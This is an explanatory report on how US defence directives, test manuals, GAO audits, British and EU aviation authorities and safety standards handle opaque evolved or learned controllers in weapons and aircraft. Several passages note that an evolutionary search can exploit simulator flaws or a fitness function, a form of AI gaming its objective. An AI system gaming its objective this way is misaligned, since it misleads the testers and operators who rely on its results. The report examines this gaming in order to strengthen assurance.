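The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

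Both kinds must go through verification, validation and realistic tests. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. A high win rate against ordinary opponents would not meet this standard, as the attacks on KataGo showed. The directive sets no figure for sufficient confidence, so officials have to decide case by case how much testing is enough. It also requires the weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.

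The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Read literally, this would exclude a circuit that its own makers cannot explain, but the text also allows a weaker reading. Designers need only provide what is "appropriate", given the possible consequences of an unintended attack. "Technologies" could also mean evolutionary search itself, which an engineer can explain without being able to explain the design it produced. The directive's principle of traceability fits the weaker reading, because it calls for an appropriate understanding of the technology and the development process, with auditable methods and documentation. A complete record of the search would satisfy much of this principle.

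Three senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The intended use determines which weapons need this approval. Suppose engineers evolve one controller and the armed forces consider four uses for it:

| Use of the controller | Does the directive apply? | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Flies an unarmed reconnaissance drone | No | Not needed |
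| Flies an armed drone that attacks only targets an operator selected | Yes | Not needed |
| Shoots down missiles attacking a staffed base, under an operator's supervision | Yes | Not needed |
| Selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes | Needed twice |

The controller could contain the same numbers and faults in all four cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a real weapon near one of these boundaries, Anduril's Altius drone. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack.

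A modified weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones and take it outside the scope of the earlier review. This rule is hard to apply to a new evolutionary run, which may change every number in the controller but leave the surrounding software and the mission unchanged. Officials could classify the result as a new algorithm or as a parameter update, depending on whether they are cautious or in a hurry.

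The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness, arguing that the right level of judgement changes with the circumstances. Military doctrine may be moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an April 2026 revision anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

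The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive, which made the update due on 3 September. It also required a review every year; CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available to outsiders.

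### What testers must obtain

Operational testing means trying a system in realistic conditions, with the kind of people who will use it. The Department of Defense sets its rules for testing AI this way in Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI", and the department plans to update it when test methods for these mature.

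The manual therefore leaves out the training method behind the most prominent learned combat agents. Evolved controllers are a borderline case, because a program manager could count them among the "adaptive algorithms" that the manual covers or among the advanced types that it excludes. An excluded weapon must still meet the testing requirements of Directive 3000.09, but its testers have less detailed instructions.

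The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train a model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth, independent set to themselves. It must not repeat any case from the other three, and it must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for erroneous inputs.

The cases are pictures for an image classifier, and would be simulated patrols for the drone that flew on through pulsed jamming. Withholding some of those patrols would not have revealed the drone's fault, because the simulator left the pulses out of every patrol. The manual offers some protection against this by requiring testers to track simulation versions and check how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its surroundings.

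Developers may repeat the training until a model reaches the required scores. If they also resubmit it after every failed independent test, a bad model may eventually pass by luck. Under the manual, the independent test set should grow over time, which helps, but an auditor would also want to know how many earlier versions had failed.

Testers are to help shape contracts so that they get access to the developer's computing environment, training data, trained models and training methods. The manual's wording suits neural networks. For an evolved controller, the buyer would have to translate it:

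| What the manual lists | What a buyer of an evolved controller should ask for |
|---|---|
| Training and validation data | The simulator, its change history and the scenarios used in the search |
| Model architecture and trained parameters | The encoding and the exact winning design |
| Training methods and settings | Every version of the fitness function, the mutation settings and the random seeds |
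| Independent test data | Withheld scenarios, some of them run in another simulator or on a real aircraft |

The manual does not ask for rejected candidates, although an auditor may need them to find out when a fault first appeared.

Some suppliers refuse this access. The programme manager must ensure that testers receive the developer's data, the trained models and the necessary rights, and the director of operational testing must approve exceptions for programmes he oversees. If a supplier provides only a sealed system, testers can run their withheld cases through it and record the scores. But without the training data they cannot confirm that the cases are new to the model, so a supplier that had trained on similar scenarios could get an inflated score without the testers knowing.

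Testers must also assess how well people can interpret the model's decisions and whether users can predict what the system will do outside its normal operating conditions. The manual sets no minimum for either, so an opaque design can enter service despite a poor result, but the officials who decide can see that weakness.

Test evidence has to be kept current when a system is updated. Test plans must state when and how often developers train the model, which tests they will repeat, and how each version differs from the last. Program managers must decide in advance what will trigger more tests after fielding. Testers also have to support monitoring of the system in service and ways to switch it off or return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version is especially useful with an evolved controller, because operators can do it before anyone knows what is wrong with the new one.

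### Fewer people to apply the rules

Five months after the manual took effect, the office that wrote it lost much of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and promised a more lethal, ready and efficient force. Staffing later partly recovered.

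The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some of the remaining officers had to oversee more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Legis1 gives the number of affected programmes as 173. Spread evenly, that would be 1.4 programmes for each of 126 posts, or nearly six for each of 30. These figures are rough because not everyone in the office oversees programmes and the cut was partly reversed.

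The loss matters more for an opaque design than for a conventional one, because evaluators must rely mostly on test results. Judging those results requires someone who knows how a search can exploit a simulator.

GAO has also looked at how individual projects follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI. For its report of 14 October 2026, it surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects then in development, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, says the guidelines have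 limited force because they come from a memo rather than a department instruction.

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know the monitoring plan. But an evolved or learned controller needs that plan more than most software does, because without monitoring, an accident may be the first sign that its surroundings have changed.

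In another review, GAO found that the department's test policies did not fully reflect leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development, though its policies for software and urgent purchases came closer. After reviewing 13 AI purchases at four agencies, GAO recommended that the department require officials to systematically collect lessons from such purchases, and the department agreed.

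### An imaginary purchase

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (June 2026), Lugo and Davis tested the rules of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the US defence department's main route for buying software. A programme on this route first writes its strategies for purchasing, testing, cybersecurity and support, then develops and releases the software in short cycles.

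Lugo and Davis, both at Purdue University, devised two hypothetical programmes, one to buy an AI system and the other conventional software. They divided each purchase into episodes and followed these through the documents and decisions of the planning phase. At each point they judged whether the official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for what the programme needed to do.

The guidance covered modular development and general cybersecurity consistently. It gave little or no direction on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain, or handling performance that declines as conditions change. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but officials had to find them and decide how to apply them. Someone planning tests for a learned target recogniser might therefore get clear instructions on protecting its network but very little on when a retrained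 version needs another test. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the existing pathway and changing its standard documents, rather than creating a wholly separate route.

The study used imaginary programmes, so it assesses only the written guidance, and a capable programme office might do better than its instructions. The paper's list of 20 principal documents also omits Manual 5000.101, which covers training data, model versions and tests after an update. Some of the gaps may therefore be narrower than they look. But if two researchers mapping the rules left the manual off their list, a busy programme manager could overlook it too.

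An evolved controller would probably fare worse in the same exercise. Officials can at least adapt rules on training data, but a simulator that a search can exploit is a different kind of risk. Lugo and Davis did not include it among the properties of AI they used to judge the guidance.

### What contracts can secure

A newer instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, covers code that AI helps to write. It requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified input and to review and test it about as rigorously as code written by hand. People must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that projects must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

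These rules should cover control programs that a language model evolves in systems like AlphaEvolve. An auditor would know which language model proposed the changes, but the instruction as reported does not require the fitness function or the discarded programs. Without those, she could not find out why a threshold in the code has the value it does.

The same instruction requires contracts to secure enough intellectual property and data rights for the long-term operation, maintenance, modification and cybersecurity of software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, but that list does not include accident investigation. A contract could give the armed forces every right they need to run and modify a controller but let the supplier keep the simulator, which an investigator would need to restart the search.

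Buyers have the most power to demand a controller's search history and simulator before they choose a supplier. Once a squadron depends on the controller, the supplier can charge heavily for the search history or may no longer have it. If a company considers its simulator a trade secret, the contract could require it to deposit a working copy with a third party, who would release it after a serious accident. The buyer should also have the deposited copy run once, with the original seeds, to check that it produces the delivered controller. Otherwise a missing file may go unnoticed until investigators need it.

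Contracts also have to cover the replacement of components. According to MeriTalk, the June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to review its procurement processes so that it could quickly bring in advanced AI models from several vendors. Competition between vendors gives a buyer an alternative when one supplier refuses access, but the armed forces may also replace opaque components more often and have to test each new one.

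### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI issued in November 2024. Major defence organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, so an auditor has a named person to approach. The directive implements five principles that the ministry published in 2022. One requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its outputs, and designers must include ways to gain that understanding. NATO's members made a similar commitment in their 2021 AI strategy, whose principles of responsible use include explainability and traceability.

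Both texts, like Directive 3000.09, depend on the word "appropriate", and none of the three states how much of a system's inner workings someone must explain. One official could therefore accept a well-tested evolved controller because its operators understand what it does, while another could reject it because its engineers do not understand how it works. Suppliers would learn more from a public record of a few such decisions than from the principles.

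### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues that fielding an imperfect system can be less dangerous than waiting too long for a better one. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, he called months- and years-long staffing and committee cycles unacceptable, and said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Some past delays came from confusion rather than caution. Lawfare reports that certain leaders in the department treated the earlier version of Directive 3000.09 as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons because the purpose of its review was unclear.

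The case for speed is strongest for defences against drones, where delay leaves people exposed. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force saying it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The October 2026 memo requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and explain any refusal in writing. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the official release as copied by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, adds that legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need.

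Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up on 30 September, applies a similar approach to autonomous weapons generally. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". This is partly helpful for opaque designs, because trials against inventive human opponents provide better evidence than a supplier's simulator.

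Choosing weapons by their results in exercises resembles an evolutionary search, with the exercises as the fitness function. The winners will be good at whatever the exercises reward. If nobody jams the radio links or drives civilian vehicles through the range, a weapon that handles jamming and civilian traffic badly can still come first. It will then first meet those conditions in combat, where its mistakes may kill people.

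It is also unclear who would independently check the results. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would then test weapons it wanted to field, which makes outside oversight more important. Hegseth wants a similar command in place by October 2027, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggested in early December 2026 that the annual defence authorisation act might not support it.

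Critics of haste argue that weak testing leaves troops with weapons they will not trust. This is plausible, since one F-16 pilot expected his colleagues to switch off the aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system after a single false recovery. There appears to be no public data comparing this loss of trust with the harm from delay for any real autonomous weapon, so both sides rely largely on judgement.

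Some delays are less disputed than others. If a file waits three months for a signature, a deadline removes the wait without removing any evidence. Two services that use an identical weapon can also sensibly share a completed legal review. Reusing old results is risky when the weapon has changed. Under the counter-drone memo, the services will not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Engineers cannot know whether a newly evolved controller creates a new risk until they test the system again.

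Much of that testing can be fast. If each of the drone's 3,000 scenarios takes five minutes of simulated flight, a hundred processors running in real time could repeat them all in two and a half hours. The Department of Defense already requires testers to automate as much as possible. Flights against a real jammer take much longer to arrange, but they are the only tests in this example that could have revealed the missing pauses. A programme that cuts them to save time loses the evidence it most needs.

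## How airworthiness and safety regulators have responded

Even after a weapon satisfies its buyer's testers, it needs an airworthiness authority's permission to fly. No airworthiness authority appears to have published rules for evolved controllers, but several have published guidance on learned systems, and a team with an evolved controller would have to start from that.

### Who approves a military aircraft

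The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind international civil aviation, does not cover military aircraft. The EU's main aviation regulation excludes aircraft on military duties, and its AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Each country therefore approves its own military aircraft, and in the United States each armed service approves its own fleet. Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An inquiry had severely criticised the aircraft's safety case, the argument meant to show that it was safe.

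Military authorities still borrow heavily from civil rules because the same companies supply both markets, military aircraft fly over the same towns as airliners, and few defence ministries could maintain a complete set of software standards alone. The British authority's list of assurance frameworks includes DO-178C alongside the defence standards. But civil rules barely cover an enemy who is trying to make the aircraft fail, so a military authority that borrows them has to add its own rules for that.

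### The British notice

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) is a five-page notice, RN/2025/04, on AI in systems that affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety. The authority regards AI as one more way of developing a system, so the result needs enough evidence of the right types, like any other system. It concedes the main difficulty, which is that AI differs from ordinary software in its low-level requirements and in how engineers verify them, and that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify. The authority says it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve this "without architectural mitigation".

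In practice, no recognised set of tests or analyses would be enough to make an opaque flight controller acceptable. The applicant has to design the surrounding system to contain the controller's failures. The authority suggests safety monitors developed by traditional techniques, and for drones it also mentions manual overrides and kill switches.

The safety case should include all the risks of using AI and the uncertainty in any numerical estimate of them. Suppose the team behind the elevator controller estimates that it will break its 10-degree limit once in 100,000 hours. If the only evidence is 30,000 test hours without a breach, the team should also state in the safety case that those hours rule out only rates above one breach in 10,000 hours.

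For flight control, flight management and propulsion, the Military Aviation Authority wants clear performance targets for the conditions in which the system will be used. The worse the consequences of failure, the more confidence it wants that the system meets them. If AI replaces existing software or a human decision, the applicant may be able to argue that it is "Globally At Least Equivalent". Suppose the old flight computer issues one dangerous command in 100,000 hours. By the 3/*n* rule, its replacement would have to run for about 300,000 hours without one to show that it is no worse. "Globally" seems to mean that overall performance is compared. If so, an evolved controller could fail in situations that the old computer handled safely, as long as it did enough better in others.

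The route to approval depends on the aircraft. If it needs full certification, the applicant raises a review item and agrees the approach with the authority. For other military drones, scrutiny depends on the risk to life, the drone's technical characteristics and how the armed forces plan to use it. The same opaque controller might therefore need much less evidence for flights over an empty sea range than for flights over a town.

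The authority also covers applicants who cannot comply because no suitable standard exists or because their AI is too unpredictable. It says they should still gather evidence from trials, tests and analysis, and monitor the system in service for signs that it is unsafe. But it adds that nobody can test such a system in all foreseeable conditions, and that testing is no substitute for appropriate development assurance. The makers of an evolved controller cannot supply the usual kind of development assurance, so their remaining option is containment, which can enforce a limit on elevator angle but cannot meet a requirement to recover from a spin.

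The notice's main weaknesses as guidance are that it gives no figures and leaves the decisive questions to private agreements between the authority and each applicant. However, it states openly what nobody yet knows how to do.

### Tracing requirements to data instead of code

One of the documents that the British authority recommends to applicants was still unfinished in late October 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, have worked together on AI in aviation since 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) outlined what a new standard would need. The draft standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*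 (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later gave a target of 31 December 2026.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives the most detailed public account of the draft, which they warn may change. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all benefit from a single standard on both sides of the Atlantic.

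In conventional development, engineers trace each requirement down to lines of code. The draft inserts another stage between the system's requirements and the code. For a network that reads airport signs, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Turn the system's requirements into requirements on the network and the programs that prepare its inputs and outputs. One might be that it must read signs in rain.
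2. Turn those into requirements on the data, such as a minimum number of rainy images with correct labels.
3. Train the network on one part of the data, tune it on another and test it on a third.
4. Put the finished network on the aircraft's computer under the existing software and hardware standards, and check that it still performs as it did after training.

An auditor can then trace "in rain" to the rainy images and the network's score on them, but not to any particular weight. The fourth step guards against changes introduced when engineers move the trained network to a flight computer. Training usually happens on powerful machines, so engineers may round the weights or rewrite the program to make it fit.

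For practical reasons, the draft starts with models that developers train on labelled data before installation and do not change afterwards. Each label gives the right answer for one case, so testers can measure how often the model is wrong. Testers can also check a fixed dataset for gaps, and freezing the model ensures that the version they approved is the one that flies. This kind of training, called supervised learning, is also the most widely used and best understood in industry.

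The first edition covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. It would not apply to the elevator controller, which is a level A function.

### What the European and American agencies accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels: level 1 assists people, level 2 acts under their oversight, and level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. In November 2025, EASA published a proposed set of general specifications in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that these cover levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, and leave reinforcement learning for later. A second proposal is to connect the specifications to the rules for particular kinds of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving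 towards these domain-specific requirements in September 2026.

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will at first accept only applications with no learned component at level A or B. It also wants learning to be supervised and offline, and will not lower a component's level merely because the component is a small part of a larger system. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that certified systems may not keep learning in operation. Developers must retrain them on the ground and introduce each new version through a documented change process.

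EASA requires enough explanation for developers and certifiers to justify a model's behaviour and for users to interpret its outputs. It does not automatically reject an opaque design, but it expects additional safety measures when the model's logic cannot be fully understood.

Whereas EASA began with general guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects and generalise later. Its 2024 roadmap calls for using existing methods wherever they still work and starting with low-risk uses. It prioritises "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, over "learning" systems, which continue to change. It also suggests gaining experience with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

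The first notable case was a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a slower algorithm and is a level D function. The company described the network, its training and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could meet the rules. The network was a good first case because the conventional algorithm could presumably supply the right answer for any number of test cases. Developers usually turn to evolution when they have no such algorithm.

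The FAA thinks the draft joint standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. It has listed properties that applicants should measure instead, including the model's precision, its expected error, its behaviour outside its intended conditions and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

Some of these suit evolved designs well, because testers can measure them without knowing where the design came from. For example, in the original form of the four-rule fuzzy version of the elevator controller, with the stick 80 percent back and the speed near 260 knots, the command changes by 0.12 degrees for each knot, so an airspeed error of 5 knots shifts it by 0.6 degrees. Precision is harder to measure because it requires an expected value for each output, and a search that scores whole flights doesn't define one.

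### Designs outside the scope

Reinforcement learning, which produced the agents that flew on the X-62A, has received much less attention than supervised learning, and evolutionary search has received almost none.

| Guidance | What it covers | Reinforcement learning | Evolved controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324, draft | Supervised learning, levels C and D | Separate report on the gaps due in June 2027 | No known provision |
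| EASA's general specifications, proposed | Learning from data, with or without labels | Planned for later | No known provision |
| EASA's concept paper, third issue, draft | Adds more techniques and level 3 | Included | Not in the announcement |
| British notice | AI that affects flight or safety | Allowed, but supervised learning recommended first | Not named |

EASA (2026) released the draft concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. Besides reinforcement learning, it covers symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or logic. A team with evolved fuzzy rules might argue that these count as symbolic. That would reasonably describe the finished rules but would not account for the search that produced them, which can go wrong by exploiting flaws in the simulator.

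The British authority also points applicants to AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety arguments about machine learning, but it has the same gap. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that AMLAS addresses supervised learning and does not directly apply to reinforcement learning, and offers an adapted version. The paper's running example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting anything, a task very different from air combat.

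The rules against learning in service don't apply to an evolved controller that no longer changes once it is in use, but they might apply to ALPHA, which adjusts its own firing range during a mission. The British authority warns of "significant certification challenges" for safety-related systems that adjust their behaviour using real-time feedback.

A technique left out of guidance is not forbidden, since an applicant may still propose another route to approval. But the applicant starts with no agreed list of evidence, which makes the process expensive and its outcome hard to predict.

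### Three properties in place of a process

The framework that Luettig and colleagues described, with its requirement of "innocuity", offers one such route. It is called the Overarching Properties. Instead of prescribing steps, it asks the applicant to show that a product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition says under foreseeable operating conditions.
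- **Innocuity:** any part that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied these to a level A function. Most of them work for GE Aerospace, and they did the study for the FAA, which has not adopted it as policy. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system compares the three estimates and steers the aircraft.

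They used a network that other researchers had trained on about 179,000 images from a flight simulator, all of one aircraft type on one runway. Before training, those researchers had shrunk each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels. On separate test images, the network's error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under overcast skies, but 15.7 at night.

Innocuity was the most difficult property to show. It requires that any part of a system not needed to meet the requirements does no unacceptable harm, but nobody can identify those parts in a network. Paul and colleagues instead list every way the network could contribute to unacceptable harm and require a remedy for each, either in the network's own requirements or in the equipment downstream. If the list is complete and every remedy works, no part of the network can do unacceptable harm, whether or not the requirements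 need it.

A wrong answer to a normal image is on the list, because no network is right every time and this one cannot detect its own mistakes. The remedy is for the flight management system to raise an alarm when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. If a cycle lasted a tenth of a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres a second would travel 60 metres before the alarm. The more serious weakness is that networks trained on the same images may make the same mistake at night, in which case their estimates would agree and there would be no alarm. Paul and colleagues call the triple arrangement a simple notional example, so this is a fault in the illustration more than in the method, but it shows how much the method depends on the quality of each remedy.

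The same three tests work on the elevator controller, evolved in the simulator that silently limited every command to 10 degrees:

| Property | Result for the evolved controller |
|---|---|
| Intent | The written limit is right, but the simulator does not represent the real aircraft |
| Correctness | Tests in an independent simulator reveal commands of 40 degrees |
| Innocuity | Four hand-written lines can contain those commands, but not a failure that nobody has listed |

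To establish intent, the team has to write requirements separately from the fitness function, because the function also rewards candidates that are only partly right. Paul and colleagues also require that development data suit the foreseeable conditions and contain no incorrect samples. The equivalent for an evolved controller is a check on the simulator and its scenarios. A careful check would find the hidden limit before the search began.

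Correctness depends on withheld test data, as in the US test manual. A military team would also have to widen the range of conditions it treats as foreseeable. Paul and colleagues require the training data to cover all known "non-adversarial" variations, which is reasonable for a civil runway. That requirement would not have called for the scenarios missing in the reconnaissance drone case, because the enemy's pulsed jamming was adversarial.

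Innocuity is again the limiting factor, because the argument needs a complete list of possible failures. Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for non-deterministic systems in the real world. The approach still improves on counting covered lines of code, since each entry on the list is a specific claim that a critic can challenge.

So far the runway study offers an argument with little evidence. It leaves open how to give a network a failure probability, how to test whether data represent a complicated environment, and how to detect a network's failures in operation. Its claims cover only neural networks trained by supervised learning, though it suggests that other techniques may fit with changes.

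### Factories and power plants

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controller that closes a valve when pressure in a chemical plant gets too high. Standards for several other industries, including car manufacturing, derive from it. It has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest, and its tables give a recommendation for each software technique at each level.

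In the 2010 edition, one table lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1 and marks it "not recommended" at levels 2, 3 and 4. The entry covers only AI that helps a running system deal with faults, and it was written before modern neural networks became common. A team may still use a technique that is not recommended if it records its reasons and agrees them with the assessor, so the entry is not a ban on AI, although engineers often cite it as one.

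The entry may not apply to an evolved valve controller that stays fixed after the search. The team would still have to meet the standard's other requirements, which assume that people specified and reviewed the design. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, that treats AI more directly. It sorts technology into three groups: technology that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. The three-gate warning circuit would belong in the first group even though it evolved, since an engineer can check all four of its cases. Thompson's tone circuit would probably belong in the last. This division is more useful than one based on whether a design counts as AI, but the report is voluntary guidance.

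### Excluding, confining or accepting opaque designs

Regulators can exclude a design that nobody can explain, limit it to tasks where failure does little harm, or accept other evidence in place of an explanation. Most combine these approaches. EASA excludes systems that learn in flight, limits other learned systems to the lower levels of criticality, and accepts evidence about their data.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to exclude more. It told Halldale that "black box" systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety systems aboard aircraft. Exclusion is quick to apply and hard to evade by argument. But a rule based on how a design was produced would exclude the wrong designs. It would bar the evolved warning circuit, even though an engineer could have drawn an identical one by hand. It would also have barred an evolved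 antenna that engineers could measure in every direction. Exclusion is easier to defend for designs that are hard to verify by either measurement or proof.

Confining learned systems to low-risk functions lets developers and authorities gain experience where mistakes do little harm, but that experience is weak evidence of safety in dangerous functions. Suppose a learned altitude adviser runs for a million hours without a fault. That record supports a failure rate of at most three per million hours, which is about 3,000 times the one per billion expected of the most critical systems. The adviser's low criticality rating also depends on the pilot catching bad advice, which automation bias makes less likely.

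Confinement may rule out most intended uses of combat drones. An aircraft that flies and fights with little supervision would fall under EASA's level 3. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that the agency expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none before 2050 for systems that people cannot override. Military authorities do not have to wait for those dates, but if they go ahead sooner, they will have no civil precedent to follow.

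The objection to accepting other evidence is that an applicant can nearly always produce some, even for an unsafe aircraft, as the Nimrod's safety case showed. Assessing an argument written for a single system requires skilled reviewers, and two authorities may reach different conclusions about it. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that companies will have to certify the same system twice, at a cost that could keep useful technology out of aircraft. They have a commercial reason to say so, but the concern is reasonable, and it would be greater for evolved designs because reviewers have no earlier approvals to compare them with.

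Even so, this is the only response that could allow an evolved controller to perform a critical function. Authorities could reduce its main weakness by publishing a complete worked case for a harmless evolved component, including the evidence, the reviewers' objections and the reasons for the decision. Later applicants would then know what had persuaded an authority, and critics could look for possible failures that everyone involved had missed.
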